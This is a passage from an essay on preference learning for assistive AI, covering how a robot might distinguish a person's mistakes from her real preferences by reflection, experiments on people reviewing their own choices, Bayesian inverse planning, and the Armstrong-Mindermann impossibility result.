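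Finally, *the order in which a person considers the options can change which one they endorse*. Suppose a widow has had a fall and is deciding where to live. She prefers her own flat to her sister's house for independence, her sister's house to sheltered housing for company, and sheltered housing to her own flat for safety. If she compares two options, drops the one she likes less and compares the other with the third, she always ends up with the option she considered last. For example, if she starts with the flat and her sister's house, she chooses the flat, and then chooses sheltered housing over the flat.

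A designer could have the robot treat a decision as a mistake only if the widow would reject it whatever order she thought in. None of her three options would then be a mistake, since each wins under some order. Moving to a damp basement would still be a mistake, because she likes it less than all three. The robot will find fewer mistakes this way, but its findings won't depend on an arbitrary choice by the designer. Yudkowsky is similarly cautious. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI he proposes calls a programmer or shuts down instead of guessing. He also trusts a distant, wiser self more when it warns against something than when it recommends something the present person can't understand.

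### Objections to ideal advisers

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that a single adviser could know enough to compare whole lives. The adviser would have to know what each life is like from the inside, and some experiences exclude others. One of his examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society holds. An adviser who has lived many other lives can't experience that life as the Amish person does. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, she still has to recover all the memories at the end and weigh them from a single point of view, and it isn't clear that this would be a fair one. Sobel also worries that the adviser might see her actual self the way we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

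These objections are strongest for choices between whole lives. An adviser to the woman who asked for the wrong jar needs to know only that it holds salt. The widow's choice is closer to Sobel's cases, although she could learn a lot by spending a week in sheltered housing. Railton's adviser also has to consider what she would want if she were in the actual person's position, without her superior knowledge. That should make her less contemptuous of an ordinary life, but it may not.

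In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati asks why the adviser's wishes should matter to the actual person. She argues that taking in so much information could change someone's character, so that the adviser no longer speaks for her. For example, a shy woman who had experienced a thousand other lives might stop being shy and want her actual self to give parties, but it is hard to see why the shy woman should care about that wish.

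Rosati suggested a remedy herself in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). An idealised version of a person has authority only if the actual person, thinking about it in ordinary good conditions, would care what that version wanted for her. This is another reason for the robot to keep the reflection short, since the smoker already respects the opinions she has on a calm morning.

### Is there a rational person underneath?

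Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden challenge a different assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, removing the distortions caused by the shell should leave the agent's true preferences. Infante and co-authors find no psychological evidence for such an agent.

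They develop the point with a customer in a cafeteria who takes cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is there. It is hard to say what he has got wrong, though economists often call this a mistake. He has no false belief and has made no error of logic, and even with unlimited knowledge, attention and self-control, he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first. He has no preference between cake and fruit that is independent of the display, so removing errors won't reveal one.

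The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct for errors without believing in an inner agent. That seems right in the salt jar case, where the woman would change her order if she knew what the jar contained. Endorsement on reflection requires only that a person would reach an answer by reflecting, not that the answer existed beforehand. The cafeteria customer might not reach one. If he would not, a robot serving him should conclude that neither choice is a mistake, rather than declare that he truly prefers fruit. The criticism therefore means that the standard will give an answer less often, and designers who expect one every time will be tempted to supply their own.

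In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong place to start. They think people construct preferences from values and reasons. In their account, a person making a decision first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her, then weighs the values against each other where she can, and finally decides. The smoker might rate a cigarette highly for relief and badly for health, but be unable to say how much health the relief is worth.

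When someone can't weigh her values against each other, she may have a *preferential gap*, in which she neither prefers one option nor likes them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Philosophers distinguish a gap from indifference by improving one option slightly. If she were indifferent, an extra hundred pounds a year in the secure country should make her prefer it, so if she still has no preference, she has a gap. A reward function can't represent a gap, so a robot that uses one will treat one option as better or both as exactly equal, however long she has thought about the choice.

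Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still recommend aligning AI systems with informed, post-reflective preferences where possible. They also suggest interpreting mistakes through *resource rationality*, the view that many apparent biases result from a sensible use of limited time and attention. For example, someone who follows a habit instead of planning every meal may be saving effort. This view allows for error without assuming a perfect reasoner inside each person, and it gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer.

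When a person's preferences conflict, change or don't settle a decision, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should act as a good assistant would, by a standard that the people it affects should agree on. This helps in the widow's case, because a good human assistant who knew she was torn would arrange visits and set out the costs, but wouldn't tell her what to choose. The standard helps less in deciding whether she has made a mistake, because a good assistant also has to judge what she would think of her decision later.

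### Do people call their own choices mistakes?

Economists have tested a small version of this standard by showing people their own inconsistent choices. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) defines a mistake as a choice that violates a principle and that the person would not maintain once she understood what the principle and her choices implied. The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

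Participants first saw six rules for choosing between lotteries, and decided whether to have each rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. They then chose among lotteries in 33 problems, some of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the rules in them. Finally, they saw each case in which they had broken a rule they had asked for, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

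About 85% of participants wanted each rule. To check whether people were just agreeing with whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about 11% wanted these. But people who wanted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't wanted it, and the difference is not statistically significant.

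The table shows what people did about the 468 conflicts between their choices and the standard rules.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
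| If you choose A over B, choose A mixed with C over B mixed with C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Ignore any part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| If you choose A over B once, always do so | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

When participants resolved a conflict between a rule and their lottery choice by changing only one of them, they changed the choice 79% of the time. With the opposite rules, they did so only 36% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the rule violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards, but they don't claim that violations are mistakes in general.

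The 36% suggests that some people change their choices to fit a rule even when the rule makes no sense. The evidence was clearer in an online version with 500 people, which tested only the rule about mixing lotteries. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. Those who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick click may show a strong preference for the rule, but it may also show that the participant was going along with it.

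Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got a very different result. They thought the absurd opposite rules might have made the standard ones look better. They also thought the original display had hidden good reasons for breaking a rule. In one of their problems, a random number decides which column applies:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
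|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but A has a 42% chance of paying €9 and B only a 38% chance. The second rule in the earlier table therefore favours A. In the last column, though, someone who chose A gets nothing and sees that B would have paid €30. If she chooses B, she misses out on at most €21. A person who hates regret could fully understand the rule and still choose B.

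Herweg and colleagues tested four standard rules, but not their opposites, on 237 people in Bonn. Everyone reviewed all of their relevant choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. A violation counted as a mistake if the person in the end endorsed the rule and changed her choices to follow it, and as intentional if she rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Of the 948 combinations of a person and a rule, 240 fit one of these definitions. About 70% of those were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Mistakes were about as common as intentional violations only for the rule about better chances.

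Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people, focusing on the first rule in the table. They confirm that people want to follow the standard rules, but find evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only the first and third of the six rules. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a more demanding rule even when someone points it out.

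The share of violations that people call mistakes depends heavily on the rule and on how the researcher asks. People may also keep a choice without reflecting on it, because they are tired or didn't understand the conflict. These participants all reconsidered small gambles within a single session, whereas the smoker's problem has lasted for years and she already knows that her choices conflict with her goal.

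### How a robot could estimate the standard

A robot can't observe what someone would endorse after ideal reflection. It can ask her at different times and use her answers as evidence.

*Asking in advance* means asking before the situation arises, ideally when the person is calm. The smoker might tell her robot on Sunday morning, "If I ask for cigarettes, remind me that I'm quitting." She isn't craving a cigarette then, so her answer is fairly independent of the decision it will apply to. But she can't fully foresee the situation she is answering about. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment chose rules before they knew which lotteries were involved, and sometimes dropped a rule once they saw what it required.

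*Asking afterwards* avoids this because she knows by then how things turned out, but it brings back the problems with later satisfaction. The robot should ask whether she would make the same decision again knowing only what she knew when she made it, so that she doesn't judge it by good or bad luck. It should also keep a record of what she said before it tried to influence her. If she says in March that she wants to quit smoking, the robot praises smoking all spring, and she says in June that she doesn't want to quit, her June answer is weak evidence of what she would endorse on reflection.

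*Asking again after a delay* works when the decision can wait. Herweg and colleagues' review of earlier experiments found that people who reconsider lottery choices tend to become more consistent with standard decision theory, even without being taught its rules. But a later answer isn't always better, since the smoker may want a cigarette even more an hour after her first request. If she gives the same answer on a calm morning and on a bad evening, the robot can be fairly confident in it. If her answers always differ, the robot has found what Yudkowsky calls muddle. *Constructive Alignment* raises the same difficulty, since people have preferences over different spans of time and it is unclear which should have authority.

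The robot's wording also matters, because "Are you sure?" suggests that the order is wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck instead showed people both sides of a conflict and let them change either. A robot could say, "You told me you were quitting, and you've asked for cigarettes. Would you like to change either of those?" This makes it easier for the smoker to say that she has given up on quitting.

The robot also needs something like the opposite rules, to find out how often she changes her mind simply because it asked. Suppose it asks again about a batch of suspicious orders and she reverses 40% of them. It also asks about some orders that it has no reason to doubt, and she reverses 15% of those. If she always reverses a real mistake, and reverses a sound order 15% of the time, the share of mistakes m among the suspicious orders satisfies

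0.40 = m + 0.15 × (1 − m),

which gives m = 0.29. So about 29% of the suspicious orders were mistakes, and roughly one reversal in four was not a correction at all. If she recognises only 80% of her mistakes when the robot asks, the estimate rises to 38%. The same answers therefore support quite different conclusions, depending on how well she notices her own errors.

Asking more often doesn't necessarily help, because people get tired of answering. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

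## Inferring a goal from a mistaken choice

People tire of questions, so a robot has to learn much of what it knows about them from their behaviour. The woman who asked for the wrong jar wanted sugar, but an observer could infer that from her request only by knowing that she had mixed up the jars. A robot doesn't know about the mix-up in advance, so it has to infer her goal and her error together from the same behaviour.

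### Running a model of the person backwards

The usual method has four steps.

1. List the possible explanations. Each one combines a goal, some beliefs and some biases, and each gets a starting probability.
2. For each explanation, calculate how such a person would act. Researchers call the rule that turns her goals into actions, biases included, a *planner*.
3. Multiply the starting probability of each explanation by the probability it gave to what she actually did.
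4. Divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

This is Bayes' rule:

P(goal, beliefs, biases | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, beliefs, biases) × P(goal, beliefs, biases).

For example, a woman walks to cupboard A, which holds the plates. She wants either a plate or her mug, and the robot considers these equally likely. The mug used to be in A, but someone has moved it to cupboard B, and there is a 0.6 chance that she thinks it is still in A. For now, we assume that she always walks to the cupboard where she thinks she will find what she wants.

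| She wants | She thinks the mug is in | Starting probability | Chance she walks to A | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 37.5% |
| Plate | B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Mug | A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 37.5% |
| Mug | B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The products add up to 0.8, so the probability that she wants the mug is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. A robot that assumes her beliefs are true considers only the second and fourth rows and concludes that she certainly wants a plate. The robot that allows for false beliefs also raises the probability that she is wrong about the mug from 60% to 75%, because she would have been less likely to head for A if she had known where the mug was.

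The two robots' estimates differ more if she opens A, leaves the plates alone and goes on to B. Suppose she carries out her intended action nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite. The first robot assumes her beliefs are true, so it infers that she slipped once, either by going to the wrong cupboard for her mug or by walking away from the plate she came for. It therefore puts the probability that she wants the mug at 50%. The second robot puts it at 85%, because she could have made the whole trip without a slip if she expected the mug to be in A. It could then tell her where the mug is, much as the robot in *MindHelper* (2026) corrects a person's outdated belief once it blocks their task.

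The calculation also works when the person knows the true state of the world and the observer has to guess it, as in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024). The observer lists every combination of a goal and a possible world, then updates the probability of each combination after each of the person's actions. A car that did this would treat its owner's grab for the wheel as evidence about whether the road is icy as well as about what she wants.

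The second step is usually the hardest because someone has to write the planner. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model for part of this work. The model is given a description of a goal, a belief and an action, and classifies the action as likely or unlikely.

### The donut shop and the vegetarian café

Evans and colleagues added a bias to the list of unknowns. Their planner allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, and k sets how steeply the value falls. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If she must choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the values are 3.23 and 3.44, so she prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A person who discounted by a fixed percentage per day would never reverse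 herself, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same however far off the rewards were.

How such a person behaves depends on whether she foresees the reversal. A *naive* agent expects her future self to rank the options as she ranks them now. A *sophisticated* agent predicts her future choices correctly and plans around them. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who is naive, and Beth, who is sophisticated. Each walks across a grid of streets to find lunch.

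As a made-up example, suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 9 and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 24. One branch of the donut shop is 3 steps away. The direct route to the café takes 7 steps and passes another branch after 4. At the start, the discounted values are 24/8 = 3 for the café, 9/4 = 2.25 for the nearer donut shop and 9/5 = 1.8 for the further one. Both women would like to eat at the café.

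Alice takes the direct route. When she reaches the donut shop's door, a donut is worth its full 9, while the café, still 3 steps away, is worth 24/4 = 6, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same and takes a 9-step route that avoids the door. At the start, the café is worth only 24/10 = 2.4 to her by this route, but that is still more than the nearer donut shop is worth. Without this detour, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, since she would end up with a donut either way.

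An observer can infer Alice's preferences from her path. If she mainly wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer branch. She passed it up, so with these figures the café must be worth more than 18 to her. She gave in at the door, so it must be worth less than 36. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a similar result, that either Alice chooses very erratically, or she is naive and prefers the café, though not by a wide margin.

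If the observer isn't sure what Beth knows, her detour has another possible explanation. Suppose her route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have set out for noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. Under the model, this explanation is plausible only if she also values noodles highly. If she knew the shop was closed, she would take the same path however much she liked noodles, so the observer couldn't infer from it how much she likes them.

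Finally, Evans and colleagues gave the model three lunches by one person. She ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café visit. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inference is that she prefers donuts and that the café visit was noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and this rose when the researchers lowered the initial probability of very erratic behaviour. The detour has so much influence because it is hard to explain if she prefers donuts, whereas temptation easily explains why she would eat donuts despite preferring the café.

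This result depends on which of her rankings counts as her preferences. Evans and colleagues use her values before discounting, so the donut is a mistake by definition. Someone who thinks a hungry person at the shop door knows best what she wants would accept the same calculations but disagree that the donut was a mistake. The smoker in the previous section regrets each cigarette, so what she endorses on reflection agrees with her undiscounted values. But a person who is glad afterwards that she ate the donuts may simply like spontaneity.

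### How people explained the same lunches

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then saw either Alice's path or Beth's and rated four explanations. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk.

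The second experiment left out this background, and participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. The model could represent most of them, such as that Alice might not have known about the nearer donut shop, or might have liked the further one better. The three best explanations for each path were the same for people and the model, and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it explains Alice's path only if her values happen to fall in a narrow band, like the one between 18 and 36, while the higher-ranked explanations don't need such a coincidence.

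In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and said which place the walker preferred. Of these, 54% chose the café, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the true figure could be below half. The result is still far from what we would expect if people had only counted visits.

All three experiments compare the model with human observers, who could be wrong. Alice is fictional, so nobody could check the observers' judgments by asking her what she preferred. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list better standards of comparison and more realistic tasks as priorities for later work.

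### Plans that stop short

Many tasks are too complicated to plan to the end, and a person who thinks only a few steps ahead may walk into a dead end. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches ahead for a limited time, follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when it runs out. The observer can't see how long the person searched, so it treats the length of the search as random, with medium lengths the most likely. It keeps many guesses about the person's goal and current plan, and discards those that stop fitting the person's actions. This method outperformed a standard Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, often with far less computation, because the observer never has to work out a perfect plan for every possible goal.

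*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added slips in carrying out a plan and temporary confusion about the goal. The size of an error often shows which kind it is. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys, the step looks like a slip. If she gets as far as the bus stop first, she probably forgot to plan for the keys.

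Eighteen people watched animations of a character in a maze, and their guesses about its goal were compared with the new model's. The character wanted one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the character uses a key on the first of two doors to the red gem without collecting the keys it will need later, and gets stuck at the second. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would never get there. The new model inferred the same goal at that point. The noisily rational model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, which was now the only gem the character could reach without a key.

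This failure is bad for an assistive robot because it happens exactly when the person needs help. In the model, a noisily rational person looks all the way ahead and errs only in picking individual actions. She would be unlikely to use her key on a door that leads nowhere, so under the model, the dead end is evidence that she wanted something else.

Across all 16 animations, the new model's answers correlated at 0.87 with the average human judgement, the highest of the models tested. On animations that contained only slips, it did slightly worse than models that allow only for slips. In a second experiment, with 27 people, characters spelled words with lettered blocks. When one character stacked "paer", people identified the goal as "pear" once all the letters were in the tower, before the character had corrected anything.

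### Wrong beliefs about a device

A person can know what she wants and plan well, but still fail because she is wrong about what her controls do. This is common with powered wheelchairs and robot arms, where a joystick may not move things the way a beginner expects. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such a person as acting sensibly on slightly wrong beliefs about how the world works, and try to infer those beliefs.

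Their method has two stages. In the first, the system watches her attempt tasks whose goals it already knows, such as steering to a marked spot, and searches for the physics under which her actions would have been close to the best ones. It needs several tasks because, with only one target, a model in which every button leads straight to that target would fit anything she did. In the second stage, the system watches her pursue an unknown goal and interprets her actions by the physics she seems to believe in. The first stage requires known goals because an unusual goal and an unusual belief about the physics can explain the same behaviour. When Reddy and colleagues tested a rival method that learned goals and beliefs together, it did much worse.

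One simulated user had to move an object to a target but ignored inertia and acted as though each key set the object's speed, when each key actually gave it a push. The object kept overshooting, and either swung back and forth around the target or went off the edge. From these failed attempts, the system correctly inferred that the user was ignoring inertia and treating the keys as speed controls.

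Reddy and colleagues then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 games with help and 45 without. People played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and their actions best fit the physics of a slower version of the game. For each command, the assistant worked out where the player expected the craft to go, then gave the command that would bring the craft closest to that point.

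With the assistant's help, people landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Although the assistant was replacing their commands, they felt more strongly that it was doing what they meant. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a significant change.

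The study doesn't establish that the players held a false belief about gravity. They may have understood the game but been unable to plan at full speed, a possibility that Reddy and colleagues raise. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and slowing the craft might have helped on its own. The method assumes that a person's understanding of the device stays fixed. A wheelchair user who practises will lose her misconceptions, and a robot that keeps correcting for them will start to introduce errors.

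### Forgetting

Sometimes the false belief comes from forgetting a fact. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who has lost her phone and searches several places that make no sense to an onlooker. Her search may be sensible given what she remembers.

Zhu and colleagues studied this in a simulated T-shaped maze. An agent can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, and then has to go to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, each memory of having seen the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. They trained an agent to do as well as it could at each rate of forgetting, and the resulting agents behaved quite differently.

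- With perfect memory, the agent looks once and goes straight to the correct arm.
- With a 40% chance of forgetting, it stays in the room to look several times. One memory survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If it has three such memories, there is a 52% chance that at least one survives.
- With a 70% chance, it sets off, forgets, and goes back to check.
- With a 100% chance, it doesn't bother to look, and picks an arm at random.

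Each agent does the best it can with the memory it has, and its pattern of behavior shows how good that memory is. An observer who assumed perfect memory would instead see indecision in the middle two cases and carelessness in the last. When the observer had to estimate the agent's rate, the average error fell by 95% after 78 steps. Similar rates were hard to tell apart at first. For example, when the true rate was 0.4, 0.6 remained plausible for some time.

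The estimate is useful because different people need different help. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what she had seen for a small penalty, or tell her where to go for a larger one. It mostly did nothing for users with good memories and gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It gave direct instructions to users who forgot almost at once, because they would have forgotten a reminder before they could use it.

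The users were all simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the observer assumed. Human memory is less regular, and a single rate of forgetting can't always describe it. For example, a person with dementia may clearly remember a kitchen from forty years ago and look for her cup where she kept it then.

### A change of mind

A change of mind can look like a mistake. Suppose a woman has been making a salad and picks up some chocolate. If she picks up an item by mistake in one action in ten, and that item is equally likely to be any of 20, the chance that she picks up chocolate by mistake is 0.005. If she switches to a new recipe at 2% of steps, and one new recipe in ten starts with chocolate, the chance that she switches to a recipe that starts with chocolate is 0.002, so a mistake is two and a half times as likely.

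Then she fetches milk. The probability that she slipped twice, first to chocolate and then to milk, is 0.005 × 0.005. If she has switched to a recipe with chocolate, milk might come next three times in ten, so the probability of a switch followed by milk is 0.002 × 0.3. The odds are now 24 to 1 that she has switched. A slip was the more likely explanation at the first step, but a robot that took the chocolate away then would have been wrong.

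Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a cooking robot for this problem. It has 30 recipes and many ways of making each. The robot tracks several subsets of a person's past actions as she cooks. As long as at least one subset fits a recipe, it assumes that she is still making the same dish. When none does, it infers that she has switched and looks for earlier steps that might still be useful, such as chopping fruit for a smoothie when she is now making a parfait. It first discards the actions that appear in the fewest recipes.

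The robot also takes on steps that many of the remaining recipes share. These steps are likely to be useful whatever she is making, and doing them leaves her the steps that differ between recipes, which makes her goal easier to infer.

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot with simulated cooks on all 870 ordered pairs of recipes. Some cooks kept to one recipe, some switched halfway, and some switched and also made a mistake on one step in ten. When cooks switched, the robot identified the new recipe sooner than an earlier method that relied mostly on recent actions, and the cook and robot wasted fewer steps. In the one demonstration with a physical robot, a researcher began a berry smoothie, then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The robot took this as a switch to a parfait and helped with that.

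To help someone cook, the robot only needs to know what she is making now, so it doesn't matter much whether an action that no longer fits was a slip or part of an abandoned plan. The difference would matter if the robot could override her, because she would want a slip undone, but undoing her action would be wrong if she had changed her mind. The method also needs a complete list of possible goals, so a cook who starts inventing her own dish will look like someone who keeps changing recipes.

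### People who are still learning what they like

In all these cases, the person knows what she wants, but someone on a new diet or in her first week with a feeding robot may not know yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help a person who is still learning what she wants.

A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem about learning by trial and error, named after a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays out at its own unknown rate, and the player has to balance trying new arms against using the best one so far. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. The person then sees the payoff, but the robot sees only her requests.

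In one example, a robot serves a person one of four breakfasts, each of which she enjoys on some fraction of mornings. She orders one, the robot serves the one it estimates she is most likely to enjoy, and only she knows whether she enjoyed it. *Regret* measures failure as the number of enjoyable breakfasts she can expect to miss compared with always having the one she enjoys most often.

If she already knew her tastes and made only random errors, the robot could serve whatever she had ordered most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret would then stay finite however long it served her. The same rule can fail badly if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she would enjoy toast on 60% of mornings and mango on 80%, but her first mango is a bad one. She goes back to toast and never orders mango again. The robot sees her repeated toast orders and concludes that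 toast is her favourite. Her mistake was reasonable given her experience, but neither she nor the robot will collect the evidence that would correct it.

A robot that accounts for the fact that she is still learning can break the cycle by serving mango again. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who most often orders the breakfast with the best record so far. The robot tries every option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise serves the one the person orders most. The share of mornings with the wrong breakfast then shrinks towards zero. When they trained a robot that had to choose between acting and letting the person act, it learned a similar routine, in which it served every option equally at first, then watched what the person chose, and then kept to that.

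The most surprising result concerns a strategy called *win-stay-lose-shift*, in which the person orders the same breakfast again if she liked it and switches to another at random if she didn't. She does poorly alone because she abandons even her favourite after every bad morning. But the robot can work out from her next order whether each breakfast was good, since she repeats the good ones and switches after the bad ones. By keeping a tally, which she doesn't do, the robot can choose as well as if it had tasted the food itself.

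In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this person had a regret of roughly 7 alone and 3.5 with the robot. The best strategy followed without help had a regret of 3.2. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training of the robot.

A person who performs better alone may be harder to help, because when her judgement is good, her choices can reveal less about what she has just experienced. Suppose she has enjoyed porridge on 18 mornings out of 20. Today's bowl is bad, which lowers her average from 90% to 86%, and tomorrow she sensibly orders porridge again. She would have done the same after a good bowl, so a robot that sees only her orders can't tell whether today's was good or bad, and can't improve on her judgement.

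Random choices also make it harder for the robot to infer what a person has experienced. A person using *Thompson sampling* orders each option with the probability that it is the best, given her experience so far. This strategy finds the best option in the long run, but she may order mango because she liked it or only because she is still exploring. The robot improved such a person's total reward by only 0.6, compared with 3.75 for someone using win-stay-lose-shift. Across the strategies tested, the more information her first five orders carried about the best option, the lower the pair's regret, with a correlation of −0.82. Chan and colleagues also prove that, to pick the best of N options with a chance of error of at most f, the robot needs her orders to carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best.

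The trained robot made things slightly worse for the person who followed the near-optimal strategy. It could have avoided this by serving exactly what she ordered, so obedience is a reasonable fallback for a robot whose owner learns well. But for most of the learners, a robot that assumed they knew their own tastes did worse than no robot.

These simulations involved no people, and people may explore new options in ways that match none of the strategies. The simulations also kept tastes fixed, whereas a person can get bored of porridge. Win-stay-lose-shift is much less appealing if her orders take effect directly, because she then has to eat whatever she orders as a signal.

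The advantage comes from the robot learning whether she liked her breakfast, though, and she could signal that without ordering badly. Chan and colleagues note that a person would be just as easy to help if she always asked for one particular option after a good result and another after a bad one, regardless of what she wanted next. A button for rating breakfast would give the robot the same information and let her keep ordering porridge.

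## Why behaviour alone does not separate mistakes from preferences

A robot that infers goals from behaviour starts with a list of possible explanations written by its designer. Because the designer had allowed for false beliefs, the robot could work out that a woman who walked to the wrong cupboard might want her mug. The designer had also left out some explanations, such as that she walks away from whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot can't learn both what people want and how they go wrong from observation alone, although it would be safer if it could.

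### Any goal fits any behaviour

In one model, a person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that π = p(R). The robot knows π perfectly, so it can already predict what the person will do in every situation and can learn nothing more by watching. It still has to infer p and R from π.

One theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person does.

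Take the smoker from earlier, and suppose that every evening she either smokes or doesn't, and always smokes. Here are three explanations.

| Explanation | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | Planner | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and wants to smoke | 1 | 0 | Pick the highest value | Smokes |
| She is perfectly irrational and wants not to smoke | −1 | 0 | Pick the lowest value | Smokes |
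| She is indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smoke, whatever the values | Smokes |

Under each of the three explanations, she smokes every cigarette with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, a robot that considers the explanations equally likely on the first evening will still consider them equally likely after seeing her smoke ten thousand cigarettes. But the robot should fetch her cigarettes if the first explanation is true, hide them if the second is true, and do neither if the third is true.

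Allowing for random errors doesn't remove the problem. In the noisily rational model, only the product of β and value affects what a person does, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the assumption that β is positive rules this out in the usual model. Doubling β and halving all the values also leaves the predictions unchanged, so a robot can't tell whether someone has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

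Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. If a woman always picks tea over coffee, a robot doesn't know how she feels about cocoa, but it can find out by offering her some. But observing the smoker in more situations doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because each can be extended to cover any new situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and co-workers, which implies that whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible loss. The robot can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

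### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. It seems natural for a robot to do the same, since "she picks whatever is worst for her" sounds like a strange theory. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with the most general measure of simplicity they knew, *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

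Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of a woman's behaviour is a million bits long. A planner and reward function that together explain her behaviour can't be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function is also a program that reproduces her behaviour.

The three explanations in the table add almost nothing to that million. The first assigns a value of 1 to whatever action the program outputs and 0 to every other action, then adds a line that picks the highest value. The second is the first with two minus signs added. The third sets every value to 0 and uses the program itself as the planner. All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

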